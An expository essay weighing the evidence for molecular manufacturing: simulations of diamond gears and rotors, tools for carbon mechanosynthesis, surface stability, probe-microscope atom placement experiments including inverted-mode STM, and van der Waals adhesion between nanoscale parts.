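Most simulated machine parts come from designs by Drexler and Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who worked on molecular manufacturing. Pictures in *Nanosystems* and its successors made these parts familiar. *Molecular mechanics and molecular dynamics analysis of Drexler-Merkle gears and neon pump* (1998), from the California Institute of Technology, covers two planetary gears, in which small wheels roll between a central gear and an outer ring, and a pump for neon atoms. The designs had up to 10,000 atoms. The researchers let the atoms settle into low-energy positions under two different force fields. This was a sensible precaution, because a shape that holds together under only one set of formulas may be an artefact.

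The software company Nanorex later made such simulations possible on a laptop. The Foresight Institute's *Nanomechanical simulation of atomically precise universal joint* describes a run with 3,846 atoms that took about 24 hours. Two motors turned the shafts at 100 gigahertz, or 100 billion turns a second. The Foresight Institute's *Differential gear simulated Drexler joins Nanorex* reports another run, in which a differential gear went from rest to 60 gigahertz in 65 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), turning about twice if it sped up steadily. That is long enough to reveal teeth that jam at once, but it gives very little evidence of whether a gear could run for a day.

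In *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, Jones drew the opposite lesson from the Nanorex animations to the one their makers intended. He wrote that they showed very clearly that the parts wobbled, and that in at least one of them energy visibly leaked from the driven motion into random vibration. But programmers run simulated gears very fast, because a gear at one gigahertz takes a nanosecond to turn once, which is a long time to simulate. Hogg and colleagues warn that high speeds can distort parts and excite vibrations that would hardly matter at the intended speed. The Nanorex runs may therefore exaggerate some problems, and they are too short to show others.

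Jones's complaint about fixed anchor points is easier to assess. An atom that the program holds still acts as an infinitely stiff mounting, so the simulated part wobbles less than a real one would. How much less depends on what the program holds, which varies a good deal between simulations. Lin, Heinze and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Lubricants on the Rotational Transmission between Solid-State Gears*, simulated two meshing six-toothed diamond gears, each about 12 nanometres across. Lin, Croy and colleagues (2022), in *Atomistic Modelling of Energy Dissipation in Nanoscale Gears*, simulated a single diamond gear spinning on a flat surface. The table compares these with the rotor in its housing.

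| Simulated part | Temperature | Time followed | What the program held in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two meshing gears | 400 K (the lubricant) | 1 nanosecond or less | The centre of each gear, by a spring of 1,600 N/m |
| One gear on silica | 10 K | 0.1 nanoseconds | The bottom layer of the silica |
| Rotor in a housing | 300 K | 5 nanoseconds | 514 of the 10,345 atoms |

The springs in the two-gear simulation are 64 times as stiff as Drexler's whole arm. They let each gear's centre jitter by only about 0.002 nanometres, while a more believable axle of 10 N/m would allow 0.023. But the same simulation provides some evidence that the extra jitter hardly matters for gears of that size, because their large teeth leave plenty of room for it. Over the fifth of a turn that the runs covered, the second gear still followed the first with their centres set from 9.6 to 10.5 nanometres apart, though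 it lagged more as the gap widened. That range of 0.9 nanometres is about forty times the jitter of the softer axle.

Smaller gears are more sensitive to design. Lin, Croy and colleagues also simulated a graphene disk, a sheet of carbon one atom thick and 10 nanometres across, turning a single gear-shaped molecule on a copper surface. They tried a disk with a rough edge, one with an ordinary gear-tooth profile and one with teeth made of the same chemical groups as the molecule's own. Only the last turned the molecule in both directions. They had chosen this molecule from four candidates because two copies of it turned together over the widest range of driving forces, while pairs of the other candidates slipped or did not turn together at all. *A Nanographene Disk Rotating a single Molecule Gear on a Cu(111) Surface* (2021) gives the temperature of the copper as 10 K, close to the 5 K of the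 microscope experiments that the simulation was meant to match. At 300 K, heat would make slipping more likely.

The gear on silica tests the effect of anchoring directly. The team varied how much of the silica could move. The gear slowed down sooner when more of it could move, because the gear's energy escaped into vibrations of the surface. This effect levelled off once a layer about a nanometre thick was free. Jones was therefore right that a frozen support changes the result, but freeing the nearest nanometre is enough to model this kind of energy loss. It does not reproduce the slow bending of a long arm or a thin wall, which still requires a stiffness calculation. A gear with a radius of 5 nanometres slowed smoothly, while the speed of a 3-nanometre gear fluctuated more because the surface vibrations disturbed it.

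Hogg and colleagues came closest to realistic conditions. Their frozen atoms all sit in a stem at the edge of the housing, so 95 percent of the structure shakes at room temperature, including the supports on either side of the rotor. The rotor turned about 80 times in five nanoseconds and hardly slowed, but it also rocked about 100 billion times a second on its axle, which is a short chain of carbon atoms on each side. For a flat disc of the rotor's mass and width, that frequency implies a typical tilt of about six degrees at 300 K, which moves the rim up and down by nearly 0.1 nanometres. Nearly all of the flexing takes place in the axle, not in the diamond. The tilt does no harm if the rotor only has to spin. If the same disc had to mesh with a neighbour through teeth one or two atoms high, a movement of more than half a bond length could matter a great deal, and the disc would need a stiffer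 axle.

Jones asked for a test of a mechanism of some complexity, at a realistic temperature, on a mounting that shakes along with it. The rotor in its housing meets the last two conditions but has a single moving part. The gear on silica has a shaking support, but it is also a single part, and at 10 K it has a thirtieth of the thermal energy it would have in a warm room. The meshing gears are a simple mechanism on artificial axles. A simulation could meet all three conditions without exceptional computing power. The planetary gears of 1998 were about as large as the rotor and housing that Hogg and colleagues simulated on a desktop computer, so simulating a planetary gear in a warm housing, with frozen atoms only at its outer edge, would take days or weeks. Simulating a much larger mechanism, such as Drexler's 49-part arm, would be a far bigger undertaking.

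### Tools that place carbon

A tool that builds diamond has to carry carbon to the surface and release it there. Peng and colleagues simulated tools that carry a pair of carbon atoms (a dimer). Each tool is a small diamond-like cage in which silicon, germanium or tin atoms hold the dimer. These elements bond to carbon less strongly than carbon bonds to itself, so the dimer can bond to the diamond and detach from the tool. According to the Foresight Institute, the germanium version placed its dimer at both 80 K and 300 K. Experimenters have since tried a related molecule containing germanium in a microscope at 4 K.

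The tool can also fail to release the dimer. Suppose the dimer is more stable on the surface than on the tool by an energy ΔE. If it could move freely between the two, the odds of finding it still on the tool as the tool withdraws would be about exp(−ΔE/kT). Odds of 10⁻⁸ require a difference of 18 kT, and odds of 10⁻¹⁵ require 35 kT, about a quarter of the energy of a carbon-carbon bond. Drexler and the chemist Damian Allis designed a different tool, DC10c, with this problem in mind. According to the notes on his talk in the Foresight Institute's *Molecular tool for carbon transfer in mechanosynthesis*, they did so because the fragments are highly reactive and their transfer has to be highly reliable. Jones welcomed the design as a proper use of modern quantum chemistry.

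Such a simulation can also replace cruder guesses about how large a positioning error makes the reaction fail. The program holds the back of the tool and lowers it along a chosen path. The researcher then repeats the run with the tool shifted sideways or tilted, and finds the largest error at which the dimer still bonds correctly. This distance then serves as r in the formula for the error rate. Earlier estimates set r at half the distance between two atoms, or about 0.1 nanometres, but a reaction may fail at a much smaller error.

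The Nanofactory Collaboration's *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*, a list by researchers who want to build nanofactories, calls for instruments that repeatedly place a tool to within 0.02 to 0.05 nanometres. It warns that even a very small misalignment will form unwanted bonds. Small changes in tilt should also alter the energy that a reaction releases and the energy barriers along the way. If a tool one nanometre long leans by three degrees, its tip moves by 0.05 nanometres.

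Those figures are a specification for early laboratory instruments, and particular reactions may tolerate more. But if they were strict limits, Drexler's design would have trouble meeting them at room temperature. His arm alone, at 25 N/m, would stray more than 0.05 nanometres about once in 1,900 placements, and more than 0.02 nanometres about three times in ten. The stiffer version of the whole loop, at 11 N/m, would miss the 0.05-nanometre limit about once in 29 placements, far more often than one in a hundred million.

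Cooling the same loop to 80 K would reduce misses of more than 0.05 nanometres to about one in 300,000 placements, according to the classical formula. The simulated germanium tool's success at 80 K therefore matters as much to a designer as its success at 300 K, since it suggests that the chemistry does not need heat to get over a barrier. An assembler in liquid nitrogen would be less convenient than one on a laboratory bench, but the argument for positional assembly does not require room temperature.

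A working process also requires more than a single successful placement. *A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis* (Freitas and Merkle, 2008) proposed nine tools for building diamond and worked out reaction pathways for all of them. Of the three main tools, one removes hydrogen, one adds it, and one places dimers. The other six include handles and tools for moving single carbon atoms. A tool must be emptied or refilled before it can be used again, and each of these operations can fail in its own way. The Nanofactory Collaboration's list of unfinished work includes a full survey of the wrong structures a workpiece could form during a reaction and an assessment of whether the chemistry is reliable enough to proceed without checking each step. A successful simulation of the right reaction cannot provide that survey, because the wrong structures may form along paths that nobody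 simulated.

The simulated vacuum is also perfect. The collaboration estimates that in a typical ultra-high vacuum, a stray molecule would hit an exposed reactive site after about 1,000 seconds. A tool that works a million times a second could complete about a billion operations in that time, but a microscope operator who needs minutes for each step could lose many tools.

When a reader of *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* offered the dimer simulation as an answer to several of Jones's objections, Jones replied that one study was not enough. He said it dealt with the position of the tool tip but did not settle the questions of thermal noise in complex mechanisms or the chemical stability of the parts the tools would build. The reader thought Jones was changing his criteria. But Jones's original post had asked for quantum calculations on finished machine parts, which a simulation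 of a flat surface does not provide.

### Whether small diamond parts keep their shape

A carbon atom inside diamond is bonded to four neighbours. An atom at a freshly cut surface has lost one or more of those neighbours, and its unused bonds make the surface reactive. Surface atoms often lower their energy by shifting and pairing up, which is called surface reconstruction. In small diamond clusters, the outer layers can even turn into sheets like those in graphite. Jones put this problem first among his six challenges. Designers of molecular gears had assumed that a structure is stable if every atom has the right number of bonds and no bond is badly bent. He pointed out that machine parts are nearly all surface and often contain strained bonds.

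A structure can be useful without being the most stable arrangement of its atoms. Graphite is slightly more stable than diamond under ordinary conditions, but diamond lasts because a high energy barrier separates the two forms. Chemists call such a structure metastable. How long a metastable machine part lasts depends on the height of its barrier. If atoms make ten trillion attempts a second to rearrange, a barrier of about 11 kT prevents rearrangement for five nanoseconds on average, and one of about 41 kT does so for a day. A part with a barrier between these values would probably look stable in a five-nanosecond simulation and then fail within a day. A part with a thousand weak spots needs barriers roughly 7 kT higher to last as long as a part with one.

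The standard reply is that capping each unused bond with a hydrogen atom solves the problem, because the surface carbons then have four neighbours again and are much less likely to move. The simplest example is adamantane, a molecule of ten carbon atoms in the same arrangement as in diamond, with sixteen hydrogen atoms around them. It is almost all surface, yet it melts at about 270 °C and crystallizes again without turning into graphite. Hogg and colleagues make the same argument for their rotor, citing quantum calculations in which nanometre-sized pieces of diamond keep their structure when hydrogen covers them. The best-known counterexample is diamond powder made with explosives, whose grains have a diamond core under patches of graphite-like carbon. Hogg and colleagues attribute this layer largely to the violent way the grains form and to the later purification.

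This reply is convincing for compact, unstrained pieces such as adamantane, but it covers fewer of the more elaborate designs. A bearing made by bending a slab of diamond into a ring, for example, has a great many strained bonds. In the discussion under his post, Jones said that he expected limits on shapes that depart from simple compact clusters, but did not think there was any particular limit on the number of atoms. Even the Nanofactory Collaboration lists as an open question whether the small parts in its own plans are stable or rearrange. It adds that molecular mechanics, the kind of calculation behind the familiar pictures of gears, cannot settle this without quantum chemistry.

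A part must also keep its structure while it is being built. The tools build on bare carbon, so they must first remove the hydrogen that protects the spot. According to the collaboration, only a few bare surfaces do not reconstruct, and the best-known is the diamond (110) face. Peng and colleagues placed their dimers on this face, so their success applies to an unusually stable surface. Builders would have to order their steps so that other faces are never bare for long or over a large area. Reconstruction does not always ruin a surface, because some surfaces return to their original arrangement when hydrogen goes back on. The collaboration still does not know whether bare carbon on the (111) face rearranges by itself at room temperature.

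Simulations of the two meshing gears show that bare carbon surfaces can bond to each other in a working mechanism. In some of their runs, Lin, Heinze and colleagues used a reactive force field, which allowed such bonds to form. The gears turned in liquid hexadecene, an oily hydrocarbon meant to keep their teeth apart. Carbon-carbon bonds formed between the gears in 15 of the 24 combinations of speed and spacing, always before the driving gear had turned 62 degrees. Most formed as one pair of teeth gave way to the next and squeezed out the liquid between them. In one run, the program kept turning the driving gear after a bond had formed, which tore atoms off the teeth. The paper describes the gears as carbon and leaves chemical caps for their surfaces to future work. Its result is a strong argument for capping gears, but it isn't evidence that capped gears would also stick. A further reactive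 simulation could test whether hydrogen caps would survive repeated contact under load.

The parts are too large for quantum calculations, and current force fields are not accurate enough for the reactions. The Nanofactory Collaboration expects gears and bearings to have up to about 10,000 atoms, fifty times as many as the surface in the dimer study. Lin and colleagues suggested a more powerful reactive force field for their gears, or one based on deep learning. In the second approach, a neural network is trained on thousands of quantum calculations of how the energy of small groups of atoms depends on their arrangement. It can then predict the forces in a much larger structure with far less computation. This could make it possible to simulate a whole gear, including its strained bonds and half-finished surfaces, with nearly quantum accuracy.

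Such a model is reliable only for arrangements similar to those it was trained on. One trained on perfect diamond and graphite could be badly wrong about a strained tooth with a missing hydrogen atom, which is where a part is most likely to fail. The model would not remove the limit on time either. To find out whether a gear lasts a day, a researcher would have to push the atoms step by step towards a graphite-like arrangement, calculate the energy barrier along the way, and repeat this for every weak spot on the part.

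## Laboratory experiments that place atoms with a probe

Researchers can use scanning probe microscopes to establish, at least for individual reactions, that a real tool makes the intended bond with an atom, which calculation and simulation cannot do. Physicists have used these microscopes since 1990 to arrange single atoms on surfaces, and a Canadian company now uses them to build small carbon structures with purpose-made molecular tools.

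### How a probe moves an atom

A scanning tunnelling microscope (STM) has a conducting tip that is held less than a nanometre above a conducting surface. A small voltage drives a tunnelling current across the gap, nearly all of it through the tip atom closest to the surface. As the tip sweeps back and forth, the instrument raises and lowers it to keep the current steady, and the tip's height traces the atoms below. An atomic force microscope (AFM) carries its tip on a small vibrating spring and detects forces from the surface as changes in the spring's frequency.

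The simplest way to move an atom is to drag it. The operator stops scanning, lowers the tip until it attracts the atom strongly, and moves the tip sideways. The tip pulls only upwards while it is directly overhead, but the pull gains a sideways component as the tip moves. Once this component is strong enough, the atom hops to the next resting place on the surface. According to *STM Single Atom/Molecule Manipulation and Its Application to Nanoscience and Technology*, dragging a silver atom across silver requires an electrical resistance of about 184,000 ohms in the gap between tip and surface. The resistance during imaging can be 200 million ohms, so the tip must be lowered by roughly 0.3 nanometres.

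Operators can also lift an atom onto the tip and put it down elsewhere. *Designer quantum states of matter created atom-by-atom* (2019) describes doing this with voltage pulses of one polarity to pick the atom up and the opposite polarity to release it. This is closer to what an assembler would do, but voltage drives much of the transfer, whereas mechanosynthesis relies on position and force.

*From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which physicist Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham moved atoms by mechanical force alone. Atoms on the (100) surface of silicon join in pairs called dimers, and each dimer tilts so that one atom sits higher than the other. Using an AFM at about 5 K with no applied voltage, the group pulled on a dimer until it flipped to the opposite tilt. In hundreds of attempts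 with the surface in its normal arrangement, they never flipped one dimer without also flipping a neighbour. The surrounding atoms affected the result, so aiming the probe accurately was not enough to control it.

### Noise, drift and diffusion

Thermal noise makes the tip jitter around an average position, which itself shifts over time because of drift. A metal part one centimetre long grows by about 0.1 nanometres if it warms by a thousandth of a degree, and the ceramic actuators that move the tip keep creeping for a while after each adjustment. Because drift is slow, an operator can correct for it by repeatedly finding the same reference atom. Moriarty's group used this kind of tracking to measure forces above the same few molecules for 29 hours at 5 K.

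Diffusion moves the target atom across the surface rather than moving the tip. Suppose an atom needs an energy of 12 kT, with kT taken at 300 K, to hop to the next site, and makes ten trillion attempts a second. It hops about sixty million times a second at 300 K and about once in eight months at 77 K. At 4 K, heat practically never moves it.

Cooling from 300 K to 4 K reduces the tip's jitter only to about a ninth, but it immobilises atoms that would otherwise move away and makes drift much easier to control. Experimenters therefore have good reasons to work at liquid-helium temperature even when thermal jitter would be tolerable at room temperature, so the fact that most do is weak evidence against a room-temperature assembler.

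### What room-temperature experiments show

If diffusion is the main problem, a probe should be able to move atoms and molecules at room temperature when they bind strongly to the surface, and experiments have shown that it can. In 1996, Thomas Jung and colleagues used an STM to push single porphyrin molecules across a copper surface at room temperature. Each molecule had four bulky side groups that held it in place until the tip pushed it. AFM users took longer than STM users to move single atoms, but *From Self-Assembly to Controlled-Assembly, From Optical Manipulation to AFM Manipulation* (2015) notes that they succeeded at room temperature, while the early STM work was done at low temperature.

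In 2008, Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues wrote patterns of silicon atoms into a layer of tin at room temperature. They pressed an AFM tip towards a chosen tin atom until the tin atom swapped places with a silicon atom at the end of the tip. *Multi-step atomic reaction enhanced by an atomic force microscope probe* (2016) lists several other room-temperature successes on semiconductors, including moving single silicon and germanium atoms sideways.

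Sugimoto's patterns are still among the strongest room-temperature results. Eighteen years later, Alonso Perez and colleagues single them out because each exchange left the tip usable, which is rare. But they call the tin and silicon system "bespoke" because it relies on a fortunate combination of energies and chemistry that is hard to find in other materials.

The room-temperature technique with the clearest practical use relies on electrons instead of force. Electrons from an STM tip knock hydrogen atoms off a silicon surface, and a gas then reacts at the exposed spots. Physicists have made transistors from single phosphorus atoms this way. However, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* that the gas molecules arrive in random orientations, which limits the precision of the final structure.

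Defenders of positional assembly sometimes argue that probe microscopes have already settled the question of thermal noise, because the end of a microscope tip is as small as a molecule and has been positioning atoms at room temperature for decades. This is good evidence about the last few atoms in the mechanical loop. The foremost atom of the tip and the atom it acts on are as small as anything in Drexler's design, and their bonds are evidently stiff enough for positioning atoms at 300 K.

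The argument fails for the arm, because the body of a microscope probe is far larger than Drexler's arm. Barrera and colleagues use a silicon pyramid about 200 micrometres tall, with a tip radius of about one micrometre. Treating it as a cone gives a sideways stiffness of roughly 4,000 N/m and a room-temperature jitter of about 0.001 nanometres. Drexler's arm, at 25 N/m, would jitter about thirteen times as far.

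A microscope can also produce sharp images without being accurate enough for an assembler. Each measurement typically averages over many swings of the tip, so rare large displacements hardly affect the image. If an atom ends up in the wrong place, the operator sees it and tries again. Decades of sharp images are therefore weak evidence of how often a single blind placement would go wrong.

### Moriarty's objections and the problem of the tip

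In the winter of 2004–05, Moriarty exchanged long letters with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an American group that expected molecular manufacturing soon. Jones introduced the letters on his blog in *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?*, and Moriarty and Phoenix continued the argument in the comments. Much of the argument concerned Robert Freitas's proposal for making the first diamond-building tool, which was to grow a diamond crystal on the back of a tool molecule from hot carbon-bearing gas, so that the microscope would have a handle large enough to hold.

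Moriarty doubted that the crystal would grow into the inverted pyramid that Freitas needed. The experiment cited as evidence had grown diamond crystals from seeds, but not in that shape. Phoenix replied that Freitas had a second method, in which the broken end of an AFM tip comes down on the tool molecule and bonds to it. The bonds would be random and the tool less stiff, but the tool would be good enough for experiments. Moriarty answered that Freitas himself had called such a tool inferior, because nobody could control its position, orientation or stiffness. He thought this was a serious defect for chemistry that depends on hitting a particular atom.

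Moriarty also objected to the way Drexler's supporters argued. He wrote that *Nanosystems* has detailed drawings of machinery but only briefly covers the elementary reactions needed to build it. When he questioned one of those reactions, Drexler replied that another could take its place. Drexler also thought it premature to demand a working demonstration, which he compared to asking for a moon rock before anyone had a rocket. Moriarty pointed out that *Nanosystems* suggests tip-based chemistry as a possible first stage, so it was reasonable to ask for evidence that it would work.

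Moriarty expected a limited number of mechanosynthesis steps to work on well-chosen surfaces, such as hydrogen-covered diamond or silicon. He thought most materials would fail, because a suitable surface needs strongly directional bonds, high barriers to diffusion and almost no unused bonds. At a 2005 debate in Nottingham, reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, he said that "there has not been a single mechanosynthesis experiment". Nobody had yet taken even the first step of mechanically removing a hydrogen atom from diamond.

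His group's later work gives good reason to take the problem of the tip seriously. Microscope users often improve a poor image by pressing the tip into the surface, which rearranges its end unpredictably. This hardly matters for imaging. One of the group's tips looked mangled under an electron microscope, yet it had produced atomic-resolution images and moved caesium atoms precisely, because one protruding atom was enough. In mechanosynthesis, however, the end of the tip is a reactant, so the operator has to know what it is.

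Alonso Perez and colleagues describe the difficulty of transferring single atoms with a probe. They loaded a tip with copper by pushing it into a copper surface, then tried to deposit the atoms one at a time. They once deposited five single atoms in a row, but usually the tip soon deposited a cluster of two or more. Other groups have deposited single atoms consistently over hundreds of transfers. When Alonso Perez and colleagues tried to build a cluster by adding an atom to one already on the surface, they had to lower the tip slightly to one side, because lowering it directly overhead only pushed the atom on the surface away.

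The Nottingham group also tried to move a hydrogen atom mechanically from an AFM tip to a bare spot on silicon, but failed. Niko Pavliček and colleagues succeeded in 2017, as did Taleana Huff and colleagues. Both teams put the tip over a chosen silicon atom and brought the two together to form the bond, which is the simplest form of mechanosynthesis. Huff has since co-written all three papers from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that avoids the problem of the unknown tip by reversing the usual arrangement of tip and sample.

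### How inverted-mode STM works

In inverted-mode STM, the workpiece is the probe, which has a broad, flat end, and tall molecules on the sample below act as sharp tips. Passing the probe over each molecule produces an image of the probe's end. The same molecule can then react with the atoms it has imaged.

Barrera and colleagues first heat the silicon pyramid to 1,200 °C for five minutes, which cleans it and turns its end into a flat crystal terrace tens of nanometres across. They cover the terrace with hydrogen and scatter the tool molecules thinly over a second piece of silicon. Each tool has a diamond-like adamantane cage with a germanium atom in place of one carbon. Three flexible legs attach the cage to the silicon. A pair of carbon atoms at the top is capped with iodine, which keeps the tool from reacting too early.

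The operator selects a molecule that gives a clear image and raises the voltage until the iodine comes off. The molecule suddenly appears about 0.2 nanometres taller, and its image becomes less detailed. Ultraviolet light is known to break carbon-iodine bonds and causes the same change, which is good evidence that the iodine has gone. The exposed carbon binds hydrogen very strongly.

To aim the tool, the operator fits a grid to the rows of atoms in the image and corrects for drift and creep by comparing successive scans. The operator then sets the voltage to zero, moves the probe 0.2 nanometres towards the tool and back, and takes a new image. If nothing has changed, the next approach is 0.05 nanometres deeper. In the published example, the hydrogen atom moved from the probe to the tool at a depth of 0.35 nanometres. At a wider gap, the calculated barrier to this transfer is about 46 times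 the room-temperature kT, far too high to cross by heat at 4 K, but it falls to zero as the two sides approach. After the transfer, a second tool images the spot to check the result.

At about 4 K, 27 of 28 attempts removed a single hydrogen atom, but the paper's supplementary data show that only 20 of those atoms were the intended ones. In the remaining attempt, the tool apparently broke, and the next approach went too deep and stripped hydrogen from a large area. When the team tried to remove a second atom to complete a pair of bare sites, all 24 attempts removed exactly one hydrogen atom, and 21 produced the intended pair. Altogether, 51 of 52 attempts removed a single atom, but only 41 removed the intended one.

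Thermal jitter cannot explain those misses. By the classical formula, a tool with a stiffness of 6 N/m, Drexler's estimate for his own hydrogen tool, would jitter by about 0.003 nanometres at 4 K. Zero-point motion adds somewhat more, but neighbouring hydrogen atoms on this surface are over 0.3 nanometres apart. Misalignment is a likelier cause. The bare sites can also move after the reaction. Barrera and colleagues sometimes saw one jump to the other atom of the same dimer during scanning. They could push such a site back with the microscope, which would correct some errors but also make it harder to tell how many attempts originally missed.

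### Placing pairs of carbon atoms

Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the same kind of tool to add carbon instead of removing hydrogen. They first used voltage pulses to remove the hydrogen from two silicon atoms, one on each side of the trough between two dimer rows. They then removed the tool's iodine cap well away from the site, centred the tool on the pair of bare atoms, set the voltage to zero and approached in steps of 0.05 nanometres.

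In the simulations, the end carbon first bonds to one of the bare silicon atoms. As the probe pulls away, the bond between the other carbon and the tool's germanium atom breaks. The carbon pair, left standing on the silicon with one unused bond, then tips over and bonds to the second bare silicon atom, forming a bridge across the trough. Mechanical force supplies the energy to cross every barrier, so the reaction does not need heat.

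The team repeated the process with fresh tools to place nine carbon pairs, or 18 atoms, in the shape of an X. They also added another pair to a bridge to make a chain of four carbon atoms. The table shows a sequence that ends with two such chains side by side.

| Step | Succeeded | Success rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% (89–96%) |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% (91–99%) |
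| Extend one pair to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% (81–97%) |
| Extend the other pair to four carbons | 27 of 32 | 84% (68–93%) |

If the steps succeed or fail independently, these rates imply that about 70 percent of attempts at the whole sequence would finish without a mistake. The last step may be harder because of the neighbouring chain. It was the only step in which the same wrong carbon structure appeared more than once, and the team suspects that the tool or the new carbon sometimes bonds to that chain. The lower success rate could also be partly chance, since the confidence intervals overlap.

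The team identified these structures from their appearance in the microscope. The evidence for the two-carbon bridge is strong. Its image matches a simulated one in shape and symmetry, other arrangements would look different, and chemists have made the same structure on bare silicon by another method. The evidence for the four-carbon chain is weaker because nobody had reported it before, and its simulated image includes a dark line that the real one lacks, which the researchers attribute to limited resolution. But it is by far the most stable arrangement they calculated, and the tool looked the same after this step as after placing an ordinary carbon pair.

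### How the surface and the tool change the result

Similar tools were much less reliable on silicon without hydrogen. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool deposited its carbon pair in only 107 of 197 interactions (54 percent) on bare silicon. In many others it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. Deposited pairs lay across a trough, on top of one dimer or, rarely, between two dimers. The team could seldom make more than about five planned changes in a row without an error.

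On bare silicon, a carbon pair standing on the surface can bond to any of several neighbours. On the prepared surface, hydrogen covers all but one of them. Tools also rarely pulled silicon atoms out of the prepared surface. Cowie and colleagues attribute only one of their 351 outcomes to this.

The team calculated that the bonds joining the carbon to the tool and to the surface differ in strength by only about one percent, so a designer relying on those energies alone could not have predicted that the bond to the tool would break so consistently. Drexler was therefore right that changing the reaction can fix a failed step, but experiments are needed to find out which change works, as Moriarty argued.

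Blue and colleagues also changed the tool to remove silicon reliably. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which strengthened the bond to the carbon pair by about five percent, and shortened the legs to reduce the number of ways the tool could attach to the sample. The new tool removed silicon in 63 of 63 interactions at 4 K and 100 of 100 at 77 K, and never left its carbon behind. Blue and colleagues credit the exchange of a single atom for the improvement. This is plausible, but they also changed the legs, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

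Even with no failures in 163 attempts, the true failure rate could still be nearly 2 percent. An attempt counted as a success if the tool removed silicon, even if it didn't leave exactly the intended structure. Some interactions dislodged a second silicon atom, which stayed loose on the surface. The team showed that another tool could pick up such an atom, and used the method to carve an L-shaped pit by removing about ten atoms. Finding and repairing mistakes is useful for any assembler, but it requires an inspection after each step.

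### Why some tools took hydrogen instead

In the carbon-placing experiments, 24 of the 351 attempts failed. In nine of these, the tool removed a hydrogen atom near the target instead of depositing carbon, which was one of the most common errors. Cowie and colleagues suggest three possible causes: the tool may have bent sideways, the hydrogen atom may have tunneled across to it, or the operator may have aimed imperfectly.

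At 4 K, a flexible tool can lean towards an attractive neighbour even if it hardly jitters. Hydrogen is light enough to tunnel, so even at this temperature it may jump to the tool before the energy barrier has disappeared. Aiming errors are also possible, and were evidently common in the earlier hydrogen-removal tests.

If the tool is bending, shorter or stiffer legs should help, and if the aim is poor, better drift correction should. To test for tunnelling, researchers could cover the surface with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen that tunnels much less easily. Fewer unwanted removals with the same tool and aim would suggest tunnelling. Until somebody runs such tests, the 3 percent error rate is weak evidence of how accurate a better-designed tool could be.

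### From the microscope to a molecular arm

The CBN experiments test the small molecular tool and its target, the part of Drexler's proposal that looked weakest in the stiffness calculations. They do not test the arm, because both the probe and the sample are large solid objects, and they do not test the tool at room temperature. Classical jitter is about 4.4 times larger at 77 K than at 4 K, but for a tool with a stiffness of 6 N/m it is still only 0.013 nanometres at 77 K.

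At 300 K, the same tool on an equally stiff probe would jitter by about 0.026 nanometres, which would still rarely carry it halfway to the next hydrogen atom on silicon. If the experiment failed at room temperature, drift, movement of surface atoms, or tools that came loose or changed shape would be more likely causes than this jitter. A success would be important evidence about tools and chemistry, but it would not show that a 100-nanometre arm could hold the tool steadily enough.

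The work is also slow. The operator takes an image after each small approach and then looks for another suitable molecule, because each tool delivers its carbon only once. The nine pairs in the X used up nine tools, and none of the three papers describes a way to reload them. All the work is done in ultra-high vacuum. The carbon structures are bridges and short chains on silicon, only a few atoms high, not pieces of diamond. The experiments do not include the one Moriarty asked for in 2005, which was to remove hydrogen mechanically from diamond.

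All three papers are preprints by the company's own researchers. Freitas and Merkle, who have advocated diamond mechanosynthesis for decades, and Drexler's collaborator Damian Allis are co-authors of all three. Blue and colleagues disclose that the company has filed patents on parts of the work and wants to sell the technology. They also treat the underlying data as company property, though they invite reasonable requests from academics. None of the papers includes a replication by an outside laboratory. This doesn't show that the results are wrong, nor do the commercial interests, and the papers report many failures along with the successes. The hydrogen transfers of 2017 independently support the basic idea that force can form a bond at a chosen atom, but the success rates for placing carbon come only from the company's own measurements.

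## Measurements of sticking and friction between small surfaces

A microscope probe touches its target with a few atoms and then withdraws. The parts of Drexler's arm would slide and turn against each other over much larger areas without lubricant, which the probe experiments did not test. Jones expected such parts to stick together or produce too much friction. These problems are separate because adhesion resists pulling two surfaces apart, while friction resists sliding one along the other, so two parts that cling tightly may still slide very easily.

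### Why small parts stick

Surfaces attract each other even when no chemical bonds form between them. The electrons in an atom shift about constantly, which makes one side of the atom briefly more negative than the other. This disturbs the electrons in nearby atoms, and the result is a weak attraction called the van der Waals force. It adds up over large areas, because every atom near one surface attracts every atom near the other. For two thick, flat bodies a distance D apart, the energy needed to separate each unit of area is

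W = A/(12πD²)

where A, the Hamaker constant, measures how strongly the materials attract each other. For diamond, A is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. At a gap of 0.3 nanometres, roughly the distance between unbonded atoms that touch, W comes to 0.088 joules per square metre. That is about 21 kT per square nanometre at room temperature.

If thermal motion gives the surfaces ten trillion chances a second to separate, a contact of one square nanometre would last less than a millisecond, one of two square nanometres a few days, and one of three millions of years. Heat alone will therefore not separate anything much larger than a small molecule. The attraction presses the surfaces together with a pressure of A/(6πD³), or about 0.6 gigapascals, nearly 6,000 times atmospheric pressure. Pulling one face of a 10-nanometre diamond cube straight off a flat diamond surface would take about 59 nanonewtons of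 force and about 2,100 kT of energy.

Momentum and elasticity can help large objects break free of a surface, but they help small ones much less. A diamond cube one centimetre wide has enough kinetic energy at 7 centimetres per second to break a perfect contact over one of its faces, but a 10-nanometre cube would have to move at 70 metres per second. Similarly, a compressed part stores elastic energy in proportion to its volume, while the energy of adhesion depends on its area. A diamond cube one micrometre wide, compressed by one percent of its length, stores about 600 times the energy needed to free one face, while a cube 1.7 nanometres wide stores only just enough.

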